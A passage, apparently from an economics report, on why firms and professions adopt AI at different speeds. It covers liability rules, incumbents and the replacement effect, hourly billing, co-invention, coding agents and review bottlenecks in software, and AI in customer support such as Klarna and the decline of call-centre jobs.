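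Companies might delay adopting AI because they expect these duties. A company that signs a five-year contract in 2026 will still be using the software when the duties begin, and before the amendment it would have expected many of them to apply from August 2026. If fear of these duties was an important obstacle, the use of high-risk systems should grow faster now that the deadline is later.

### Rules that speed up adoption

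Some rules can make adoption faster, because people hesitate when they don't know what is legal or who would be liable. Texas exempts legal software from its practice rule if the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and the Utah committee proposes a similar exemption. Colorado has promised not to prosecute providers that meet certain conditions, including oversight by a lawyer or other quality checks. The promise doesn't cover matters such as child custody. New York is considering a ban on legal advice from chatbots, which would also remove the uncertainty but would not help adoption.

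Insurance is another way to settle who pays. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) suggests that regulators could require AI legal services to carry insurance, as some places require of lawyers, or that providers could buy it voluntarily to win customers' trust. In the diagnosis example, 0.9% of delegated cases end in an uncaught AI error that costs 100,000, so insurance would cost at least 900 per case. A hospital might pay this to avoid a ruinous loss. But insurance alone doesn't correct the unequal liability, so the expected cost of delegation would still be at least 942, compared with 350 for the doctor.

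Making it clear who is responsible for AI's mistakes may also not be enough to get people to use it. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) raises the idea of a new kind of licence whose holders would be strictly liable for the AI outputs they sign, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Everyone would then know whom to sue, but if licence holders remained liable for only a small part of the harm from their own mistakes, they would still have a reason to avoid AI.

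Rules also partly reflect the interests of those who benefit from them. Indiana's 1851 constitution let any voter practise law, and states tightened their rules as corporations began to compete with lawyers. The Utah committee cites scholars who found that lawyers report unauthorised practice more often than consumers do. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* models a similar conflict in medicine, where professionals earn money by reviewing the AI's work. In the model, they start to oppose AI that works alone sooner if they lose this income while the hospital keeps the savings. Some of the delay that people attribute to the law may therefore come from established professions that helped write it.

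## The view that incumbents, workflows and data decide

Established firms can be slow to adopt AI even where no law protects them. Their staff, software, prices and habits suit the old way of working, and AI may not pay off until these change. Changing them requires *complementary investment* in data, software, training and reorganisation, which takes time and money. On this view, better models and looser rules achieve little until organisations have made that investment.

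The usual precedent is the electric motor. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove all the machines, and at first owners treated electricity as a cheaper steam engine. In Stanford News, the economist Timothy Bresnahan explains that the gains came mostly from placing small motors around the building, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work. According to The European's *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*, entrepreneurs took four decades to see this.

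### The replacement effect

Incumbents may also have less to gain from a new method than newcomers do. Arrow (1962) proved this in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* for a monopolist whom nobody can challenge. If a new method raises the monopolist's profit from P to P′, the monopolist gains only P′ − P, whereas an outsider with no old profit to lose can gain up to P′.

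Suppose that the number of customers for a service is 100 minus its price, and that a new method cuts the cost of serving each customer from 60 to 10. With the old method, a monopolist does best by charging 80, serves 20 customers and makes 400. With the new one, it would charge 55, serve 45 customers and make 2,025, a gain of 1,625. Now suppose that many small firms compete, so that the price is 60 and none makes a profit. An outsider who owns the new method can license it to them for 45 per customer. The price falls to 55, and the outsider earns 2,025, which is 400 more than the monopolist would gain.

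The effect matters relatively less for big improvements. If the new method cut the cost only from 60 to 58, the monopolist would gain 41 and the outsider 80, so the monopolist's incentive would be about half the outsider's, compared with four fifths in the first example. If AI became much better, fear of losing existing profits should therefore hold incumbents back less.

Arrow's result also depends on barriers to entry. If a newcomer can take the monopolist's customers, the monopolist would lose the old profit anyway, so that profit is no longer a reason to wait. The replacement effect should therefore be strongest in protected markets, such as those where a licence keeps newcomers out. *Product Innovation Incentives* adds that the monopolist can have the stronger incentive to innovate when the innovation is a new product rather than a cheaper way of making an old one.

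### Hourly billing

Firms that charge by the hour face a similar problem without being monopolists. Suppose a law firm charges 400 an hour, its lawyers' time costs it 150 an hour, and AI cuts a ten-hour job to four hours.

| | Hours | Client pays | Cost of time | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, hourly | 10 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| With AI, hourly | 4 | 1,600 | 600 | 1,000 |
| With AI, fixed fee of 3,500 | 4 | 3,500 | 600 | 2,900 |

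The firm loses 2,400 in revenue by working faster. If it can't cut its salary bill or find other work for the six spare hours, it loses 2,400 in profit too. But any fixed fee between 3,100 and 4,000 would leave both the firm and the client better off than before. The firm also loses nothing if other clients are waiting, since it can sell them the six hours at the usual rate.

A new firm with no hourly clients could offer the job for 2,000 and keep 1,400. An established firm that matched this price would keep 1,100 less than it does now, so it would rather not be the first to cut prices. Once clients begin to leave, though, it has to choose between keeping 1,400 and losing the job altogether.

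Most lawyers now use AI, so hourly billing hasn't stopped them. It is more likely to affect how much time they let AI save. If so, lawyers who work for fixed fees or a share of the winnings should use AI more intensively than those who do similar work by the hour.

### Invention by users

Even a firm that wants to change has to discover for itself what a technology is good for and rebuild its procedures around it. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) call this work *co-invention* in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*.

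They studied the move from mainframes, the large central computers that ran payrolls and reservation systems, to networks of PCs and smaller servers. In the late 1980s, technologists expected a fairly quick change, and mainframe sellers soon lost sales and market value. But large organisations were slow to switch, and their total mainframe capacity kept growing, though more slowly than before.

Bresnahan and Greenstein used data on more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States to test several explanations for the delay. They found that it depended on how complex and unusual a user's own applications were, because standard software couldn't easily replace complex, unusual ones. Hardware had historically taken only a fifth to a quarter of a computing centre's budget, so cheaper machines did little to reduce the cost of switching. They rejected the popular ideas that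 vendors had locked their customers in and that computing departments obstructed the change. These organisations were slow mainly because the change was hard, which is a different explanation from Arrow's.

The early internet shows which uses need co-invention. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb revisit data on 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Those in larger cities, where expertise is easier to find, were more likely to have advanced systems, such as software for managing customer relations. They were slightly less likely to have email and web browsing, which need little expertise and are especially useful in remote places. Like email, a chatbot needs little expertise, while handing a whole process to AI is more like installing an advanced system.

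The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) makes the opposite case. Businesses have invested in data, computing power and the cloud, and for many users generative AI is just a new app or a new feature in an existing one. This argument is convincing for augmentation, since one employee can start using a chatbot without anyone else changing anything. It is less convincing for delegation, where someone must decide what the AI may do, who checks it and what happens when it fails. AI agents can write some of the software that connects a model to a firm's systems, but the firm still has to make those decisions.

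### One task or the whole system

*Power and Prediction*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, distinguishes between *point solutions* and *system solutions*. According to Gaskell's summary in *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change*, a point solution improves one procedure and leaves everything around it alone, while a system solution also changes the procedures that depend on it. Agrawal told The European that only firms that could use AI as a point solution had adopted it quickly. Using it for anything more requires changes to job descriptions, information flows and incentives.

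A point solution, which applies AI to a single task, may achieve little if that task was never the bottleneck. Suppose a lawyer takes one day to draft a contract and other departments take nine to approve it. If AI writes the draft in minutes, the contract still takes nine days.

Improving one task can also disrupt others. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024), in *Artificial intelligence adoption and system-wide change*, model AI as a prediction tool that makes decisions vary more. For example, a shop that orders 100 crates every week might use an AI forecast and order 60 one week and 140 the next, so the warehouse manager no longer knows how many workers to schedule. The shop could rent more storage so that its orders and warehouse staffing depend less on each other, but it would then lose the savings from planning them together. It could instead share the forecast with the warehouse manager.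 In the model, close links between decisions discourage AI adoption when nobody coordinates them but encourage it when somebody does, so tightly connected organisations are not always the last to adopt.

### Access to data

A firm that is ready to reorganise may still be unable to give AI the information it needs. Paper records have to be scanned first. Records in a vendor's system may be visible to staff but closed to other software. The firm may have promised its clients not to share confidential records. And some knowledge isn't recorded at all, such as which supplier always delivers late in December. A better model can read a bad scan, but it can't open a closed database or supply knowledge that nobody has recorded.

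In the Agent Delegability Index, lack of access was the most common barrier to full delegation in office jobs, but that finding is based on language models' assessments. There is a little direct evidence from companies. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, analysed transcripts of calls between companies and their investors, where existing data infrastructure came up as something that made generative AI easier to adopt. Data can also favour incumbents, though, because a startup can design tidy systems but doesn't have ten years of customer records.

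### Evidence from adopters

If adoption depends on complementary investment, firms that had invested more before ChatGPT should have adopted AI sooner. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, tested this with the accounts of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that organisations buy and manage centrally. All of them work for OpenAI or were paid by it. They compared American public companies that had bought the product with others that had not:

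| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Other public companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development | $113 million | $10 million |

Chatterji and colleagues also estimated how much each company had built up by 2021 through spending on research and on selling and administration. They used selling and administration as a rough measure of investment in organisation. Companies with twice as much organisational investment per employee were about 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt AI in a given year, after adjusting for size, industry and some other characteristics. When the researchers left out technology and research-heavy industries, this estimate halved and was no longer clearly different from zero. The link with research spending was smaller but held up in both samples.

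This supports the view only moderately. Spending on selling and administration covers advertising and executives' salaries as well as better organisation. The difference in size is also partly due to the choice of product studied, because a small company has less need for a centrally managed product and may buy a cheaper plan or a competitor's model.

Companies that had adopted by June 2025 generated about four times as much text with the product in March 2026 as they had in June. The growth could reflect co-invention, in which staff gradually discover new uses. But use accelerated in early 2026 at the same time for all customers, whether they had just adopted or had been using the product for two years. A better product explains that more easily than slow learning within each firm does.

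Schubert's main study uses nearly all online job advertisements in the United States to examine remote work, which forced firms to move their work into digital tools before generative AI arrived. For every 10 percentage points more of a firm's jobs advertised as remote or hybrid in 2021–22, the share of its advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 was 0.4 points higher. Among occupations within the same firm, the difference was 0.7 points.

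Firms that are good with technology might do more remote hiring and adopt more AI. Schubert therefore uses only the part of remote hiring that came from outside pressure, when a firm competed for workers with firms that were likely to offer remote jobs. Using long commutes as the source of pressure gives similar results. The comparison within firms is especially useful because it holds management and industry fixed. But firms that compete for staff with technology companies might also hear about AI from them, and job advertisements show what a firm wants rather than what its employees do.

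The best evidence for co-invention comes from an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) showed a randomly chosen group of them how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. The gains in revenue were largest among the most successful startups. Information about reorganising made such a difference that capability can't have been the only limit. Startups have few old routines to protect, so finding good uses for AI seems hard even without an incumbent's burdens.

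Managers must also be willing to hand work over to AI. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* describes a study of 199 startup founders by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning. The founders' willingness to delegate mattered as much for adoption as their beliefs about what models can do.

### AI-native startups and new firms

If old workflows are the obstacle, firms that never had any should look different. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups built around AI with other American startups of the same industry and age. The AI-native ones had 25% fewer employees, a 13% higher share of engineers and about 15% lower shares of managers and entry-level workers, yet investors valued them about as highly. The gap in size was only 12% in a broader sample of venture-backed companies, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*

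Kim and Koning find that these startups stay small largely by building AI into what they sell, not just by giving their staff AI tools. Meyer's *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped* retells their example of FazeShift, which uses AI agents for work that would normally need a department, so it never created one. But valuations reflect investors' hopes as well as results, and investors have high hopes for AI companies. Kim and Koning's study also compares startups with each other, so it doesn't show that these startups work better than incumbents.

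In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million company registrations in China from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into areas of about five square kilometres and compared those where somebody had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with others in the same city. After ChatGPT came out, the areas with AI patents gained about 51,000 extra firms per quarter, or 6% of all new firms in China. All of the increase came from small firms, while fewer large ones started. Entry rose most in fields such as retail, business services and online platforms, and fell slightly in construction and manufacturing.

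This is roughly what we would expect if AI helps newcomers mainly where the work is digital. Areas with many patents of other kinds saw no comparable rise, so general inventiveness doesn't explain the pattern. A local boom in AI investment might explain it, however, and Cai and colleagues don't observe whether the new firms use AI. Few American retailers use AI, so newcomers to retail could be redesigning a trade that incumbents have left alone, though many of the Chinese firms may just be online shops.

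### Why large incumbents adopt more

Large, established firms adopt AI more than most small firms, both in the Census survey and among OpenAI's customers, although the simplest version of this view predicts that they will adopt it last. One reason is that co-invention takes money and expertise, and large firms have more of both. They can also spread the cost of a new system over more work.

Large firms may buy AI first but spread it less widely among their staff. Among companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the larger ones had fewer active users per employee, although their active users each sent about as many messages as those at smaller companies.

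The kind of change AI requires may also matter. Crouzet, He and colleagues (2025), in *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?*, used a language model to classify 10,876 twentieth-century inventions by who first made a success of them. Old firms were first with a large share, including nylon and jet engines, while new firms led in cars, aircraft and semiconductors. Crouzet and colleagues then used patents to predict how much new technologies would change the kinds of workers an industry needs, and with them its style of working. Young firms grew faster relative to old ones where the predicted change was bigger, but not where there were simply more patents. The researchers conclude that old firms struggle when new work conflicts with their existing rules, and that fear of competing with their own products doesn't generally hold them back. The second conclusion counts against the replacement effect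 as a universal explanation.

Incumbents may therefore be adopting AI as a tool while newcomers redesign the work. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expected something like this, and said in VentureBeat's *How AI adoption has yet to reveal its real potential* that the transformation would probably come first from startups. Film production may be an example. *Dream machine* (2026) describes studios that have replaced the usual production process entirely instead of adding AI to it. The established producer Fremantle has responded by setting up a separate AI-native studio, so an incumbent can also start afresh without rebuilding its main business. Newcomers may not keep their lead. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) points out that competitors can easily copy cheap applications, and that firms can later buy much of what they once had to build.

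No study cited here compares how far old and new firms in the same industry have redesigned their work. Such a study would need to record which steps and approvals each firm has removed, how much work it delegates and how much it produces per employee. If the distinction between adopting AI tools and redesigning work holds, new firms should score higher on all of these measures even when incumbents use the same models. New firms should also gain market share mainly where AI requires a new way of organising the work, rather than where a chatbot fits into the old one.

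Repeating the startup experiment in old firms would help separate the causes. If old firms, after seeing how others did it, reorganised as readily as the startups, they had mainly lacked knowledge. If they found new uses but didn't adopt them, researchers could then compare firms that would lose revenue by working faster with firms that would not. A difference between the groups would point to the replacement effect, while equal reluctance would point to old rules and routines.

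## Software engineering

Software developers adopted AI earlier than almost any other profession, and about a fifth of them now leave nearly all their coding to it. All four explanations fit this, so to tell them apart we have to compare different kinds of software work.

### From completion to agents

According to Our World in Data, the first mainstream AI coding assistants became available in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. They completed a line or a block of code as the developer typed. From late 2022, developers could also describe a problem to a chatbot and paste its answer into their program.

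Coding agents followed in 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes how these agents work. A developer assigns a task, such as fixing a bug. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running the tests, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, until it judges the task complete. The developer can approve every action or look only at the finished change.

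The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which draws on the question-and-answer site's yearly surveys. If the ceiling is 100%, this implies a slope b of about 0.8, compared with 1.02 for hybrid corn in Iowa and 0.50 in Georgia. Agents seem to have spread faster than hybrid corn did in Iowa. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using them at work rose from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in April 2026, though the April survey had only 1,100 respondents.

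JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives even higher figures. The company, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Its sample excludes the students and academics whom Stack Overflow includes, and it weights the answers to represent developers worldwide.

Developers also switch tools quickly. In the JetBrains surveys, the share using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January to 39% by early summer, while the share using GitHub Copilot, the former leader, fell from 29% to 21% within a year. A better coding model can therefore reach a large part of the profession within months.

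### What "AI-written" means

Estimates of how much code AI writes differ partly because they count different things. Programmers save their work in small steps called *commits* and submit larger changes for review as *pull requests*. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports GitHub's count of pull requests that agents drafted. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched projects for traces of agents, such as a file of instructions for an agent or a commit that names one as co-author. JetBrains (2026), in *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, asked developers to estimate the share of code that AI writes.

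| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Developers who use agents at work at least weekly | 90% |
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Share of developers' own code that agents wrote entirely | about 47% |
| Rojas, March 2026 | Pull requests that began with an agent's draft | 17% |
| Rojas, September 2026 | Pull requests that began with an agent's draft | over 40% |
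| Robbes and colleagues, April 2026 | Projects started after August 2025 with any trace of an agent | 72% |
| Robbes and colleagues, April 2026 | Older projects with any trace of an agent | 26% |

These figures can all be right because they measure different things. Somebody who uses an agent once a week to fix a small bug counts in the first row but adds little to the second. A person may rewrite or reject a pull request that an agent drafted. Google's widely quoted 75% is the share of new code at one company and excludes its existing code.

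GitHub's figure is a minimum because it includes only agents that GitHub can detect. The number of pull requests that agents drafted grew about sixfold in six months, to 110 million in September. Together with the percentages, this implies that the number of other pull requests also grew, from about 90 million to around 160 million a month. So agents either added to people's work without replacing it, or drafted many of these other pull requests without being detected.

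Outsiders find it harder to detect agents. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, identified 850,157 commits made with Claude Code by combining several methods. Looking only for the agent's own account, as many studies do, would have found 3.3% of them. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, found visible signs of an agent in 21% of 600 public pull requests in August. That is well below GitHub's September figure, perhaps because GitHub can also see private projects and signs that agents don't leave in public.

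The 72% figure probably overstates adoption among new projects in general. Robbes and colleagues included only projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and a project a few months old reaches that size more easily if an agent writes the code. Still, the difference between new and old projects is too large to dismiss. Among adopters, agents also helped with close to 30% of commits in the typical new project, compared with about 10% in the typical older one.

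### Why software was early

Four reasons may explain why software developers adopted AI early. They can test code, review it and undo a bad change, and they needed nobody's permission to use AI. Models could learn from huge amounts of public code. AI companies are also software firms, so they built tools for their own staff. Each reason predicts a different pattern of adoption within software, including in *embedded* code, which runs inside devices such as cars and medical pumps.

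| Reason for software's lead | More AI use expected in | Less AI use expected in |
|---|---|---|
| Code is easy to test and undo | New websites, code with good tests | Safety-critical and embedded code, live systems, old code without tests |
| No licence or permission needed | Any unregulated software, old or new | Software that a regulator must approve |
| Models learned from public code | Common programming languages | Rare languages, companies' private code |
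| AI companies built for themselves | AI tools and similar new projects | Embedded code, old business systems |

Comparing new websites with old embedded systems, as people often do, can't show which reasons matter, because nearly all of them predict more AI use in the websites. The surveys above also don't measure safety-critical code separately. Some narrower comparisons are more informative.

Developers use AI more for writing code than for running it. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI mainly use it to write code in areas they know, and 61% to debug. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Neither kind of work needs a licence, and the same person often does both. But a developer can throw away a bad draft, whereas a bad command on a live system can delete customers' data. This supports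 the view that AI is adopted faster where mistakes are easier to undo, although companies may also keep agents out of live systems to protect confidential data.

Use of AI agents also varies by programming language. JetBrains found that developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, which are common in web services, leave 54–55% of their code to agents. C and C++ developers rely on agents least and write 38% of their code entirely by hand, compared with 27% for all developers. Much embedded and operating-system code is in C or C++, and some mistakes in these languages pass every test but leave vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit. A lack of public code does not explain this pattern well. Models could learn from decades of public C, and Go developers use agents slightly more than Java or Python developers, even though Go has far less public code.

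AI use is less common in old code. Among the older projects that Robbes and colleagues examined, 29% of the youngest tenth contained files for an agent, compared with 11% of the oldest tenth. The share rose with project size, from 8% among the smallest to 20% among the largest. So a large code base doesn't seem to discourage adoption, but an old one might. The cause could be missing tests, settled habits or lower activity in old projects. These projects are also public, and a bank's forty-year-old payment system could be much harder for an agent to work on.

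AI agent use is catching up in critical open-source software. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) finds that, across a million repositories of this software, the share of pull requests co-authored by an agent rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

If permission were decisive, people in regulated industries would use coding agents much less than others who do similar work, but the April survey gives only modest support for this. Daily agent use was 44% in software development, 36% in health care, 35% in government and 17% in energy. It was 55% in financial technology firms and 31% in banks. Many of the same financial rules apply to both, so the difference may have more to do with banks' old systems and procedures. However, the survey's 1,100 respondents were spread over 13 industries, so there were few in each. Lawyers need a licence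 and have also adopted AI quickly, so not needing a licence can't explain why programmers use AI at all. It may help explain why they can delegate so much, because the law rarely requires a qualified person to sign for a program.

The fourth reason best explains why adoption started early. As with hybrid corn, the start depended on the suppliers, and AI companies began with a product that their own engineers could use and criticise every day. The new projects in the sample of Robbes and colleagues also fit this explanation, since their topics are overwhelmingly AI agents and tools for them. But most developers work outside AI companies, and they probably would not have kept using the tools if checking the results had taken longer than writing the code.

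Early tools and easy checking therefore seem to be the main reasons for software's lead. Public code surely helped models learn to program, but it explains little of the variation within software. None of the four reasons explains the differences between regions. JetBrains found that 32–35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea leave over 80% of their code to agents, about twice the share in Europe, although developers in both regions have access to much the same languages, tests and public code.

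### The review bottleneck

Code still needs human checking, even though it is easy to test. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using records of about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. They could compare the change at each firm that adopted AI with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted it, because the firms adopted at different times. This comparison isolates the effect of AI if the firms would otherwise have developed alike. They argue that this is plausible because the timing of adoption depended partly on how long security checks, legal approval and trials took.

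| Increase after adoption | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% | 30% |
| Commits | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5% | 23% |

All three effects of agents are statistically significant, but the only significant effect of assistants is an increase in commits. The estimates average over everyone at a firm, including people who barely use the tools.

Much less of the increase reached finished software. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that firms completed, and found small increases that could be due to chance. For agents, they can rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. Tasks had not become bigger either, judging by a model that predicts how long an engineer would need for each. But after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

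Automated tests can't replace human code review. A test can confirm that a shop's website calculates a discount correctly, but not that the discount was meant for every customer. A reviewer also has to judge whether colleagues will understand the code next year. Computers can run thousands more tests overnight, but a team can't add experienced reviewers that quickly.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also find that large gains in coding shrink before software is released. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple formula with this elasticity shows how strict the limit can be:

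output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

This illustration assumes that code and review have equal weights, and code, review and output all start at 1. If firms write 30% more code but do no more reviewing, output rises by 11%. If they double the amount of code without more reviewing, output rises by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by at most 26%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps, but no increase in total app use.

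People in the industry describe the same problem. Google Cloud reports that in its own work, the constraint moved to the people who "review, test, and integrate" the output. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who reported saving at least ten hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). A drop this large may partly reflect changes in who answered or in what they considered normal.

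The bottleneck doesn't stop individual developers from delegating to AI. In the earlier coding example, checking cost 5, and delegation would stay cheaper than doing the task by hand until checking cost 47.5. A colleague usually does much of the checking, so the developer who delegates may not notice the cost. This would explain how AI use can rise fast while firms' output barely changes.

Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, when agents drafted 17% of GitHub's pull requests, less than half the September share. Since then, more code could have worsened the bottleneck, while better models could have eased it by making fewer mistakes or doing some of the reviewing. Firms might also change how they review code, for example by having people read only the riskiest changes.

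### More use despite distrust

Developers' use of AI and their distrust of it both grew until at least 2025. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share who distrusted AI's accuracy rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025 (Tech Brew, 2025), while the share using AI rose from 62% to 79%.

The 2026 survey offered more specific answer options. Stack Overflow (2026) found that 48% trust AI's output when they can easily verify it, 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks, 12% don't trust it for most work tasks, and only 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow counts everyone with any trust at all as 87% and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. But most of that 87% trust AI only under certain conditions, so the two figures are hardly comparable.

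Developers can use agents heavily without trusting them when the code is easy to check, for instance by running tests. In the April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves. Experience seems to make delegation easier. JetBrains found that about a quarter of senior developers leave more than 80% of their code to agents, a larger share than among juniors, who more often write code with AI's help. Senior developers can probably spot a bad solution sooner, though they may also have more freedom to choose how they work.

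## Customer support and marketing

Customer support and marketing departments adopted language models almost as early as programmers did, and more American firms use AI for marketing than for any other business function. Programmers can run tests to find out whether code works, but no program can reliably determine whether a reply has satisfied an angry customer or whether a slogan is any good. A clumsy reply or a dull advertisement usually does little harm, so these two functions are a good test of whether low-stakes errors are enough for fast adoption.

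### Why support was ready

Support departments already had much of what a language model needs. They stored their chats, so developers could train models on conversations that had gone well. They also measured how long each conversation took and whether it solved the problem.

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, handles about 400,000 requests a day for help with refunds, exchanges and similar problems (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). Customers first meet a chatbot, which looks up the order and suggests one of a fixed set of solutions. If that fails, a person can take over in the same chat window, using a searchable library of standard replies and procedures. A failure by the chatbot therefore often delays the customer by only a few minutes.

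Many companies had already outsourced their customer support. To hand this work to a contractor abroad, a company has to write down its procedures, decide what counts as a good result and give outsiders access to its records. AI requires much the same preparation. A company can also shrink a contract without dismissing any of its own employees.

### Staff with AI suggestions

The best early evidence was collected before ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. During each chat, a tool built on GPT-3 suggested replies that the worker could send, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of the best workers.

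The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, and 1,636 of the workers received it. Training places were scarce, so members of the same team started at different times, and those still waiting served as a comparison group. Access to the tool raised the number of problems a worker solved per hour by 15%, from about two.

Novices gained the most from the AI tool. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. With the tool, workers with two months' experience did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't use it. Among the best workers, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly, perhaps because the tool's suggestions distracted them or led them to settle for adequate answers.

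Managers chose who received the tool first, which could have biased these results, although a small randomised pilot gave similar ones. Ni and colleagues had a stronger design, because Alibaba randomly chose which support workers received an AI assistant. The assistant made chats shorter and raised customers' ratings, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. For the top fifth of workers, ratings fell and more customers returned with the same problem. These workers handled several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat.

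Alibaba's results show that support work is hard to check. A company that looked only at speed and ratings would have concluded that its service had improved, even though the assistant did not solve more customers' problems. In both studies, a person read each suggestion before the customer could see it, and workers in the first study followed only 38% of the suggestions on average.

### What counts as resolved

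When a chatbot answers customers by itself, companies often judge it by its *resolution rate*, which has no fixed definition. Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it as the share of conversations that end with the problem solved, which was 82% before workers had AI. A company could instead count every chat that ends without a human, or exclude chats where the customer soon comes back.

Suppose 1,000 customers ask for help and a chatbot answers 800 of them. It finishes 500 of these conversations without a human, but 100 of the customers return within three days.

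| Definition | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations that end without a human | 500 / 800 | 62.5% |
| The same, without customers who return | 400 / 800 | 50% |
| Share of all requests, without customers who return | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |

Even the strictest of these rates includes customers who gave up. A resolution rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also publishes its definition, and rates from two companies may not be comparable.

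### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example of a company delegating customer support to AI. In 2024, it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, announced that Klarna was hiring people so that customers could always reach a human. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the company was testing a group of remote workers who could choose when to log in, and hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand people it employed through contractors.

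Siemiatkowski disagreed with the many headlines that treated this as proof that the AI had failed. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* quotes him as saying that the assistant was still handling about 1.3 million requests. By November, Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 employees and had saved around $60 million, CXM (2025) reports. Klarna expanded its use of AI while bringing back some human service. Its figures don't measure how well the assistant solved customers' problems, and the employee estimate depends on how Klarna converts chats into working hours.

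Klarna's human staff also make it safer to use AI. The company can let the assistant attempt more requests if customers can reach a person whenever it fails.

### Fewer call centre jobs, but more in the Philippines

In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, the only such declines since 2009. The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment had tracked other office work until ChatGPT came out, but then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general economic slowdown is therefore an unlikely cause, but better websites and apps, as well as AI, could have reduced the number of calls.

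Call centres can shrink without mass layoffs because their staff leave often. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of workers leave each year. At that rate, a call centre that replaced nine of every ten workers who left would shrink by 6% in a year without dismissing anyone.

In the Philippines, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of nearly 4%, to 1.68 million. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) points out that such totals don't isolate the effect of AI, since companies may cut some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more people without AI.

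AI may even help the Philippines attract work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the tool improved support workers' English, especially outside the United States. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. AI could therefore reduce the total number of support jobs while moving some of the remaining ones to lower-wage countries.

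The 5.3% fall is small compared with the possible savings. The forum post *Where will call center workers go* estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 with a human and only pennies with an AI system. It says the pace is slow mainly because the technology is not yet good enough, and adds that customers strongly prefer people. If this is right, companies are willing to try AI in support because errors there do little harm, but the technology's capability still limits how much work they can delegate.

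### When a wrong answer becomes expensive

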